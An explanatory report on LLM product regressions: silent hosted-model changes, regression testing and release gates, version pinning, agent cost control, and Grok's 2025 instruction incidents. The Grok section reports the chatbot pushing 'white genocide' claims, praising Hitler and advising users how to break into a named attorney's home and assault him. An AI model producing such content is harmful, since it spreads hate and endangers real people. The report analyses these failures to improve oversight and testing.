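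Anthropic promised a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which a team observes a change before releasing it more widely, for any change that might reduce intelligence. These would have helped most with the clearing bug, provided the soak lasted long enough for people to leave sessions and return. A resumed session should miss the cache once and then use it normally, so the team could have found the fault by comparing cache use on later turns, without judging the quality of answers. But developers regarded the clearing change as an efficiency improvement. If they decide themselves which changes might reduce intelligence, they could release a similar change without a soak period.

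A soak period would have done less for the other two changes. Users complained about the lower effort default soon after its release, but Anthropic did not restore the old one until April 7, so the delay was in deciding to change it back. Anthropic released the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users had not tried the new model without the limit. A gradual rollout could have separated the limit's effects from the model's only if some Opus 4.7 users had received the old prompt.

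After the serving faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on its production systems and better tools for investigating complaints. A commenter on Hacker News asked why those measures had not caught the new problems, which Anthropic did not explain in its postmortem. Only tests that ran through Claude Code itself and included an idle hour could have revealed the clearing bug. Anthropic has less excuse for the length limit, which passed weeks of testing seven months after the company promised more sensitive evaluations. Its investigations may have improved. Anthropic fixed the clearing bug 15 days after releasing it, half the time it had taken to begin fixing the routing fault, and credited users who sent reports through the feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

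The 2026 promises are more specific about when a check must run, requiring one for every change to the system prompt, but they still don't set a score that would block a release. When asked in July whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change had improved Claude Code, Wu said no, and added that the team's evaluations did not yet cover everything users care about.

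## Hosted models that change without a new version name

Anthropic could trace the faults in Claude Code because its engineers controlled the product, the servers and the model. A company that rents a model through a provider's API (the interface programs use to send requests to the model) sees only the text that comes back. If its support assistant starts answering differently, the company cannot examine the weights or the serving software to find out whether the provider replaced the model, changed how it runs or changed nothing.

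A company's program can request a model by a dated name or by an alias. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a more general name that the provider can redirect. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for gpt-5.6 goes to gpt-5.6-sol. When a provider redirects an alias, every program that uses it gets a different model, but the company's own version history shows no change.

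### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early and much-disputed measurement of how far a hosted model can shift. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts on eight tasks: two kinds of math problem, sensitive questions, opinion polls, questions that required several Wikipedia searches, programming, a US medical licensing exam and visual puzzles. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. Companies no longer build on these models, but an update to a hosted model can still break a customer's program in the same ways.

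For the programming task, the researchers took the 50 newest problems in the easy category of LeetCode, a site for coding exercises. They asked for code only and sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's replies passed on 26 problems (52%) in March and 5 (10%) in June. The score fell because the June version put three quote marks before and after the code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the judge could not run a program with those marks in it. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%.

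In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized an earlier version of the study, which did not include the 70% figure. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does when given a particular prompt). They argued that the study had found changes in behavior but no evidence of lost capability, and that the coding task had penalized the new model for output meant to be more helpful.

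Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to one of the math tasks, which asked whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the earlier version of the task were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect score. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The update had mainly changed the guess, since neither version was doing the calculation.

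Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with the critics' result because the critics chose composites with no prime factor below 30, which are hard to recognize. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could recognize even numbers as composite, while the June version classified nearly every number as composite, including the primes.

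Most of the March version's advantage came from writing out its working. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The update therefore mostly changed whether GPT-4 followed an instruction, which supports the critics' distinction. It still hurt anyone whose prompt relied on that instruction.

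The critics were right that these results could not show that GPT-4 had become worse overall. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that this was very difficult to say in general. But a change in behavior can break a program that reads the model's output, even if the model is no worse overall. Suppose an online shop's assistant writes each approved refund as a structured record for a payment program to read. After an update, the model starts to add "Here is the refund record:" above it. Every field is correct, but the payment program rejects the record and the customer gets no money. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that code already in use might break when the model's behavior changes.

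The shop can strip out the extra sentence once somebody notices it. Writing the program to tolerate stray text is also a sensible precaution, since such a program would have kept working after the change. But the next update may write the amount as "forty euros" instead of 40, and the shop cannot prepare for every variation.

The same update can repair another customer's program. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent, built with LangChain's software, that searched Wikipedia and expected the model's replies in a fixed format. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but ignored the format, so the agent could not read the output. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. A company running that agent would have welcomed the update that broke the coding tool. OpenAI could hardly have called the update an improvement or a regression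 for both companies, so each needed its own tests.

### Confirmed changes and user complaints in 2026

OpenAI has said that it changes its models after launch. On May 28, 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it was "continually iterating" on its models, so it had taken the older models' scores from recent snapshots. It warned that these scores might differ slightly from those in its earlier reports. A company that chose one of those models for its published score may now be using a version that scores differently.

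OpenAI confirmed that it had changed how it ran GPT-5.6 Sol to make it more efficient. *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the launch had roughly doubled OpenAI's previous peak traffic. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team said that subscribers would get about 10% more usage from the computing power saved. *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool* (2026), a developer's blog post, dates the announcement to July 12.

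The efficiency announcement shows that the serving changed under the same model name, but not that the answers got worse. Many efficiency improvements do not change the output, though one caused the stray characters in Claude's answers in 2025. The reports that OpenAI temporarily lowered Sol's reasoning setting in July would matter more if confirmed, because a lower setting can directly reduce quality, as it did in Claude Code. IT之家 does not list such a reduction among the changes, so the announcement does not confirm those reports.

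The evidence for the September complaints about GPT-6 Astra is weaker. On September 15, days after the launch, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), published by 快科技, another Chinese technology outlet, reported that early praise had given way to complaints of declining intelligence. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The article suggests a shortage of computing power as the reason. Another possible explanation, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention for the similar complaints of 2023, is that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more.

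快科技 reports in its headline that OpenAI had begun to fix the problem, but it quotes no statement from the company. Its evidence is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, which one user found slightly helpful. If the update helped, part of the fault was probably in the app and would not have affected a company that calls the model directly.

The article also recommends a web page meant to identify the model behind an answer. The user gives GPT-6 Astra three random challenges and pastes the replies into the page. Each model tends to produce "random" numbers in a characteristic pattern, so the page compares the replies with known patterns. This is a reasonable idea for detecting a substituted model, but the article gives no error rate, and a match would not rule out a lower reasoning setting or a serving fault.

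OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) concerns a problem that did involve the API. On October 27 the company listed three affected services, all of which customers' programs use to call its models. In its first notice, it said only that it was investigating "a potential issue" and checking the effect on users. A customer whose assistant began failing that morning would have had good reason to suspect OpenAI, but the notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" can mean slow answers as well as bad ones.

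Repeated tests provide better evidence that a model's answers have changed than announcements or complaints do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI could point that name at updated versions, which could explain the result. A company that tested only the first message of each conversation could miss such a change. However, Kirgis and colleagues did not state how small a change their method could reliably detect.

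### Negative flips

A new model version can be better on average but worse for a particular customer. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites two 2024 papers on this problem. Echterhoff and colleagues showed in *MUSCLE* that an update can introduce negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even when overall performance improves. Ma, Yang and Kästner found in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that providers' unannounced updates often made existing prompts work less well, and they recommended regression testing.

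Suppose the online shop saves 100 customer questions and tests its assistant before and after an update. The numbers here are invented.

| Subject | Questions | Old version right | New version right | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50 | 40 | 46 | 2 |
| Products | 40 | 34 | 39 | 1 |
| Refunds | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 91 | 7 |

The new version corrects 14 old mistakes and makes 7 new ones, so accuracy rises from 84% to 91%. A manager who looked only at the average would approve it, even though it now gets four in ten refund questions wrong. The delivery score also hides two new mistakes, because the new version corrected eight other delivery answers. To find such mistakes, the shop has to save both versions' answers and compare them question by question.

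Some flips do more harm than others. A wrong refund loses the shop money, while a wrong delivery estimate may only require an apology. People also adapt to a system's existing mistakes, so seven new mistakes can cause more trouble than seven old ones. If the old version always failed on gift cards, the staff may already handle those questions themselves, but nobody is checking the questions it used to get right.

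In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions were therefore negative flips, depending on how many of the changed answers were wrong both times. On the visual puzzles, GPT-4's score rose by about two percentage points, yet the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. Chen and colleagues concluded that critical applications need monitoring at this level of detail.

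Some changed answers are only random variation between runs. When Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion poll questions twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed. A company can make the same comparison by running its saved questions twice on the old version before it tests the new one. If the old version's answers differ between runs about as often as they differ from the new version's, the differences are poor evidence that the model changed.

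### Production contracts and compatibility gates

In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a three-part method for a company that rents a model to control which changes it accepts. Providers do not publish a behavioral specification that customers can test against, so in this method the customer writes one.

A production contract lists the requirements a model must meet in one product, each with a measurable threshold. The shop's contract might require that the payment program can read every refund record, and that the assistant never offers a refund after the 30-day limit and answers at least 85% of delivery questions correctly. The provider does not sign this contract and may never see it.

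The company then groups its tests by what would go wrong if they failed. It runs each test several times and records the prompt, the model's name and the time. Each group gets a separate score, so an improvement in product advice cannot compensate for a failure in refunds.

A compatibility gate compares each group's score with its threshold in the contract and blocks the update if any score misses. Someone then has to adapt the prompt, change the surrounding workflow or switch to a fallback model, and rerun the tests. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, an assistant that writes database code must pass more than 95% of one group of functional tests, keep to the required format every time and have no security violations. In the shop's example, the new version would pass on delivery questions but fail on refunds, despite its higher average.

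The proposal works much like a conventional release gate, and its main contribution is to apply one to a dependency that the company neither builds nor controls. This works well when the company can choose when to move to a new snapshot. If the provider redirects an alias or changes its servers, the new behavior reaches customers before the company has tested it. The gate can then only detect the change afterward, and only if the company runs its tests on a schedule. A team that tests every night could serve bad answers for up to a day, and it needs a fallback that it has already tested.

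#### The trial with Claude models

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON records. They entered each prompt by hand in Claude's web interface three to five times, and checked the results partly by running the code and partly by inspection.

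Authentication and database functions stayed mostly stable, while the JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in a layer of metadata, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used different error types from the other models. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 generated the record, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one because of security concerns. Some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code.

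Any of these differences could break a program that expects the older output, so the trial supports testing formats separately. It is also a useful warning to a company planning to replace one Claude model with another. But nearly all the comparisons were between models with different names. A customer who moves from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4 has chosen to change models and can test the new one first.

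Only one result concerned a possible change under the same model name. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues considered this a sign that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. It could easily have been chance, since they also found that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A model that fails a test one time in five has about a 24% chance of passing four runs one day and failing at least one of four the next. The web interface adds another possible cause, because Anthropic could have changed the instructions or software around the model without changing the model that API customers use.

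In their proposal, Chishti and colleagues also wrongly cite the fall in executable code from 52% to 10% as a change that happened without a new version. Chen and colleagues found that fall by comparing two separately dated snapshots. A customer who stayed on the March snapshot would have avoided the change for as long as OpenAI kept that snapshot available.

Chishti and colleagues called the trial exploratory and acknowledged that they set the thresholds by intuition and had no principled way to choose the prompts. They concluded that their tests revealed regressions that an overall score would hide. This is plausible, but the trial does not demonstrate it because they did not report overall scores alongside the group scores. They also did not use a gate to accept or block updates to a working product over time, which would show how many bad updates it stopped and how many harmless ones it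 delayed.

### What version pinning can and cannot guarantee

Pinning a dated snapshot keeps a company's model from changing when the provider redirects an alias. It also gives the company time to test the next snapshot before switching, and lets it return to the old one if the switch causes problems. *Backward compatibility*, in OpenAI's developer guidance, recommends pinned versions and evaluations for customers who want consistent behavior.

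In the same guidance, OpenAI classes changes in how its models respond to prompts as backward compatible, meaning that it does not regard them as breaking a customer's program. Its example is a move from the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to the August one, after which the same messages could work differently. If the shop's assistant starts adding a sentence above each refund record after such a move, the payment program stops working, even though OpenAI has broken no promise.

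It is harder to establish whether a snapshot always stays the same, because customers cannot inspect the weights. In a forum thread titled *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies*, one developer said that OpenAI had continued to alter its dated models. Someone replied that they were static and that "if something changed, it's a bug". In another thread, *Model comparison pages*, a developer accused OpenAI of nearly two years of stealth changes that broke applications overnight. A company that has run the same questions regularly since it adopted a snapshot at least has dated results to show the provider.

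A hosted model's answers can change even when its weights don't, as happened during Claude's serving faults in 2025. A provider can also change its safety policies or the default values of settings that a request leaves out. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzles with two changes to the surrounding software. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other used compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. Together they roughly tripled the score and cut the number of output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI made these changes deliberately, but a customer that pinned the model's name and left such settings to their defaults could lose as much by accident if the defaults changed. It is safer to state every available setting in the request and store those values with the prompt.

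Some models have no snapshot to pin. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, a user asked OpenAI for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest, so that researchers could publish results without the model changing afterward. A company can choose a model that has snapshots instead, or accept the risk and test more often. The second choice may be reasonable for an assistant that suggests product descriptions for a person to edit before publication, but it is hard to defend for one that approves refunds.

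Even where snapshots exist, they may not last long. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained snapshots for only a few months, which forced developers to update regularly. Updating can also be worthwhile. In the earlier example, staying on the old model would have kept 14 mistakes that the new one corrected. Pinning lets the shop delay the switch until it has fixed the problem with refund questions, but not past the old model's retirement date.

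The provider can also withdraw its testing tools. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told users of its Evals platform on June 3, 2026, that existing evaluations would become read-only on October 31 and that the service would shut down on November 30. It scheduled its stored prompts for shutdown on the same day and advised developers to move them into their own application code. Developers who keep their test questions, past answers and prompts in their own version control can still compare models after such a shutdown and run the same tests on another provider's model.

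## Unpredictable cost: Cursor's pricing change of 2025

A company that pins its model to a dated snapshot still cannot predict its bill, because token use varies from task to task. Companies that sell AI products by subscription face the same uncertainty when they set a monthly price. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, ran into this problem in June 2025, when it changed what its $20 Pro plan included and some subscribers received unexpected charges.

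### From 500 requests to $20 of usage

Under the old plan, a subscriber could make 500 requests a month to models from outside providers. A request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to a company blog post quoted by Willison. On June 16, Cursor moved the plan "from request limits to compute limits", as its *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* explains. Each subscriber now got at least $20 of model use a month, at the providers' API prices. Cursor also removed its limit on the agent's tool calls per request and gave unlimited access to "Auto", a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

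Cursor had announced the new Pro plan as "unlimited-with-rate-limits", and many subscribers thought they could use any model freely. One wrote on the company's forum that he had carelessly let conversations grow and kept pushing the agent to "try harder", although he had never come near the old limit of 500. Others could not find out how much of their allowance was left. Dataconomy quotes a complaint from a user billed $71 for one day of Sonnet 4.

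In July, Cursor (2025) apologized for communicating the change badly and offered full refunds of unexpected charges from June 16 to July 4. It explained that newer models can use more tokens on a request because they handle longer tasks. Most users' costs had stayed fairly constant, but the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Cursor had absorbed that difference when it counted requests, but subscribers paid for it under the new plan.

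Cursor estimated from median token use that $20 would cover about 225 requests to Sonnet 4. The old plan had allowed 250, so a typical subscriber lost little. But in the forum's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*, one user objected that everyone he had seen complaining got only a tenth of the promised number. Both claims can be true, because the median request cost about 9 cents, and a programmer whose requests cost ten times as much would get only 22. Such users also had the most reason to complain, so we can't tell from the forum how common they were.

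Removing the limit on tool calls made the change riskier. A user in another thread, *Feedback*, reported single prompts that cost $0.67. Previously, the agent stopped after 25 tool calls and asked whether to continue, and the user knew that continuing would use one more request. Cursor removed this rough spending limit just as it began charging for the tokens that a long request consumes.

GitHub made a similar change a year later to Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous session lasting several hours could cost a customer the same, and that it could no longer absorb the rising cost of agent use. On June 1, 2026, it began basing Copilot charges on tokens. GitHub planned to show customers a preview of their bills in early May, and it gave business customers extra credits for the first three months. Copilot customers therefore had more warning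 than Cursor's, but they could not predict what agents would cost them next month from a preview based on last month's work.

### How repeated input adds up

Agent programs usually resend the conversation history with every request, as Claude Code does. Reading a file, running a test and editing the code each tend to take a separate request, so the program sends the history many times in one task.

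If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the twentieth 40,000. The total input over *n* turns is 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns almost quadruples it. The table uses an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens.

| | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 420,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Cost without caching | $1.26 | $4.92 |
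| Cost if repeated input is billed at a tenth of the price | $0.23 | $0.71 |

With caching, the 20-turn task has 40,000 new tokens at full price, costing $0.12, and 380,000 repeated tokens at a tenth of that price, costing about $0.11. Without the cache, this task costs about five times as much, and the 40-turn task about seven times as much. A fault like the one in Claude Code in 2026 could therefore exhaust users' allowances even if they asked for no more work than usual.

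The example omits output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 500 output tokens a turn, they would add $0.15 to the 20-turn task. The example also omits Anthropic's 25% surcharge for storing text in its five-minute cache, which would raise the cached cost from $0.23 to $0.26. In real use, turns vary in length, caches expire, and many programs shorten the conversation history.

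Anthropic's *Pricing* still lists Sonnet 4.5 at $3 for new input and $0.30 for cached input. The newer Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $0.10, so the 20-turn task would cost about $0.12 with the cache and $0.84 without it. A larger caching discount lowers the normal bill but makes a caching fault relatively more expensive, here seven times the usual cost. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $0.20 in September 2026, the same 90% discount as Sonnet 4.5.

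Some prices also jump at a threshold. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for any request whose prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which would happen on turn 51 of the example. A small addition to the system prompt can therefore push many long conversations past that threshold.

Measurements of real agents confirm that input exceeds output in both tokens and cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.1 million calls by coding agents at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each, and found that input accounted for most of the cost even with caching.

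### Cost per successful task

A price per token omits both how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines all three by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per success.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) applied a stricter version to general agent tasks. It ran each task three times and divided the total cost by the number of tasks a model solved all three times.

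| Model | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Tasks solved in all three trials | Cost per task solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 114,000 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 227,000 | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 89,000 | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |

According to the price list in *TraceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than half as much per token as Opus 4.6. It used twice as many tokens and succeeded less reliably, so it cost slightly more per solved task. GLM 5 Turbo was far cheaper than either. Newer models have since replaced these, but a team can repeat the calculation on its own tasks.

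The model with the lowest cost per success may still be the wrong choice, because somebody has to find the failures. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. The first is cheaper per success, at $0.20 against $0.33. If checking each attempt takes $1 of a person's time, the figures become $2.20 and $1.44, and the second model is cheaper. A failure that nobody catches, such as a refund to the wrong customer, can cost more than either amount.

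### The most expensive tasks

Bai and colleagues found that, at the extreme, some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. For a given model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Costs differed more between problems than between runs of the same problem, and the expensive problems also varied most from run to run.

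Developers cannot easily tell in advance which tasks will be expensive. Of the problems that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their forecasts were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

A few expensive tasks can account for much of a bill. For example, a support assistant might handle 1,000 conversations a day, of which 990 cost $0.25 and ten cost $5 because the assistant keeps repeating a failed search. The daily bill is $297.50. After a release, the number of $5 conversations rises to 40, and the bill rises by 48% to $440. The median is still $0.25, so a report of the median would show no change. The mean rises from $0.30 to $0.44, but it would also rise if every conversation had become more expensive.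 These two problems need different fixes, so the team also needs to count the conversations that cost more than, say, $1 and read some of them.

Spending varies just as much between people. Over five weeks at JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. An allowance like Cursor's, which suits the median user, will be far too small for some customers.

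### Cost tests, alerts and caps

A team can measure cost before a release by running the candidate and the baseline on the same tasks, with caching set up as it is in production. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a forecast based on one 11-cent trial run had a typical error of 36% when predicting a coding task's spending under other instructions and reasoning settings, compared with 161% for a forecast without any measurement. In the same experiments, cutting a full specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so a test set should include requests as vague as those that customers write.

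The test should compare bills, because using fewer tokens does not always cost less. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool results but raised its bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that a similar cut to skills, the instruction files an agent loads for particular kinds of work, did not change the cost.

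No test set will contain every task that runs out of control, so the team also needs protection in production. A spending alert warns someone, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers these as separate settings, so an operator who turns on only alerts has no cap. An alert may also arrive when nobody is working. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes an executive who learned over dinner that his agent had wasted $1,000 in one weekend.

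Alerts on total monthly spending come too late in such a case. An alert on hourly spending, or on any task that exceeds five times its usual cost, would come sooner. *TokenCast* (2026) updates a forecast of an agent's remaining token use as the agent works, which could prompt a warning before the money is spent.

Many employers now cap spending per person. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool after overspending its AI budget. Willison (2026) considers the cap sensible and notes that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become. Even with a monthly cap, a single faulty task could use up an employee's whole allowance.

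A cap on each task prevents that if the software checks it before each request. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026), two runs with a one-cent cap stopped only after their estimated spending had reached $0.40 and $0.48, because the software checked the cap after the agent had crossed it. To enforce a $2 cap, the software should reserve the most that the next request could cost and refuse to send it if total spending and reservations would exceed $2. Agents that share a budget also have to share the record of reservations, or each may spend the same remaining 50 cents.

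### How a cap can lower quality

At the prices in the worked example, a $0.50 cap allows 32 turns when caching works but only 12 when it fails. A caching fault would therefore stop a 20-turn task before it finished, lowering the success rate instead of only raising the bill. Engineers might look for the cause in the model or the prompt, because the cap would keep the bill from rising much.

Caps can also waste money. Suppose 90 tasks cost $0.25 each, ten harder ones cost $1 each, and the agent completes all 100. A cap of $0.90 per task reduces the total only from $32.50 to $31.50, because the agent still spends $9 on the ten hard tasks before it stops. The cost per successful task rises from $0.325 to $0.35, and the customers with the hard tasks don't get them completed.

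Bai and colleagues provide the best argument for accepting some of this loss. When they compared runs of the same model on the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A cap well above a task's normal cost would mostly stop unproductive work. But a single cap for all tasks also stops difficult work that is going well, and the agent's own estimate is too unreliable to tell that work from unproductive work.

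Switching to a cheaper model at the limit keeps the service running. GitHub Copilot did this until it moved to token billing. But for the user, the switch amounts to an unannounced release of a different model mid-task, so the team has to test the fallback on half-finished conversations. The new model usually cannot reuse the old one's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation history at full price.

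When a person is supervising the work, it is often better for the agent to pause, save its progress and ask whether to spend more, much as Cursor did after 25 tool calls. An unattended support assistant can instead transfer the customer to a member of staff. In either case, the team should count every task that reaches the cap as unfinished when it compares versions, especially if cost is part of its release score. Otherwise, a candidate that stops early could look efficient.

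## Policy violations: Grok's instruction changes and coded checks on agents

Some of the rules that operators set for LLM systems are far easier for a program to check than others. Software can enforce a spending cap by comparing two numbers before each request, and an airline's software can look up whether a customer bought cancellation insurance, but no simple lookup shows whether a chatbot's reply is antisemitic. In 2025, two changes to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to break xAI's rules in public. A 2026 experiment tested how well ordinary code can keep a customer service agent within an airline's rules.

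### The unauthorized prompt change of May 2025

People on the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. On May 14, 2025, Grok began raising unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

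xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not publish that text or name the person who added it.

The change went directly into the live prompt. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Users and journalists noticed the fault because the replies were public and bizarre. xAI did not say whether its own monitoring had found it.

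xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it acknowledged that someone had circumvented it. Evaluation was not the weak point. Grok brought up South Africa in so many unrelated conversations that a test of 20 ordinary questions would almost certainly have exposed the change. But the person who made it could alter the live prompt without passing any test or getting a colleague's approval.

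Something similar had happened three months earlier. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an employee, without asking anyone for confirmation, had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users found the instruction in Grok's prompt, which xAI left open to inspection, and the company removed it. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt had helped users detect the change, but nothing had stopped one person from releasing it.

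After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change, to add checks that prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

### The update of July 2025

On July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated code that runs before the model and helps assemble its input. The model did not change. The update unexpectedly added 11 instructions that xAI had retired.

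The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and assaulting him. Stancil told the Wall Street Journal there were hundreds of such posts (Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*). xAI said it noticed undesired replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

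To find the cause, xAI's engineers used ablation, which Anthropic later applied to Claude Code's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions they blamed. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human while keeping the reply engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, the instructions encouraged Grok to continue in the same style. xAI found that the instructions could override the bot's core values.

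This explanation fits replies in hostile threads better than the posts in which, according to Engadget, Grok made Nazi references unprompted. It also leaves out another recent change, the rewritten prompt that xAI published on July 6 after Musk complained in June that Grok was repeating "legacy media". xAI had added a line instructing Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It removed that line on the evening of July 8.

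Staff may have removed the July 6 line as a precaution before they knew the cause. Or the line may have interacted with the old instructions and made them more harmful. xAI did not publish its ablation results, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

xAI's first remedy was to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The company then deleted the old instructions, restructured the code and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also said that it had added monitoring and pre-release procedures, without describing them.

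The replay would have been most useful before the release. xAI said it normally tested each new model, then tested it again inside the Grok bot with the bot's prompt and a range of simulated X users. It did not say whether the July 7 code update went through those tests. Either the tests missed a severe fault, or the update skipped them and xAI had no effective gate for code that could change the bot's instructions.

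### How the May promises held up

xAI's promise to publish its prompts failed its first serious test. The line about political correctness was not in the published history, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Employees copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically at each deployment. Automatic publication would still have missed the July instructions if it had copied only the prompt file, because other code added them later.

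The promise about review is harder to judge. The prompt's contents changed in July without an employee having to edit it, so xAI could have required approval for every prompt edit and still had the same incident. The monitoring team, if it was in place by then, did not prevent a fault from lasting overnight. Even after staff noticed the replies in the morning, they took more than three hours to switch the bot off.

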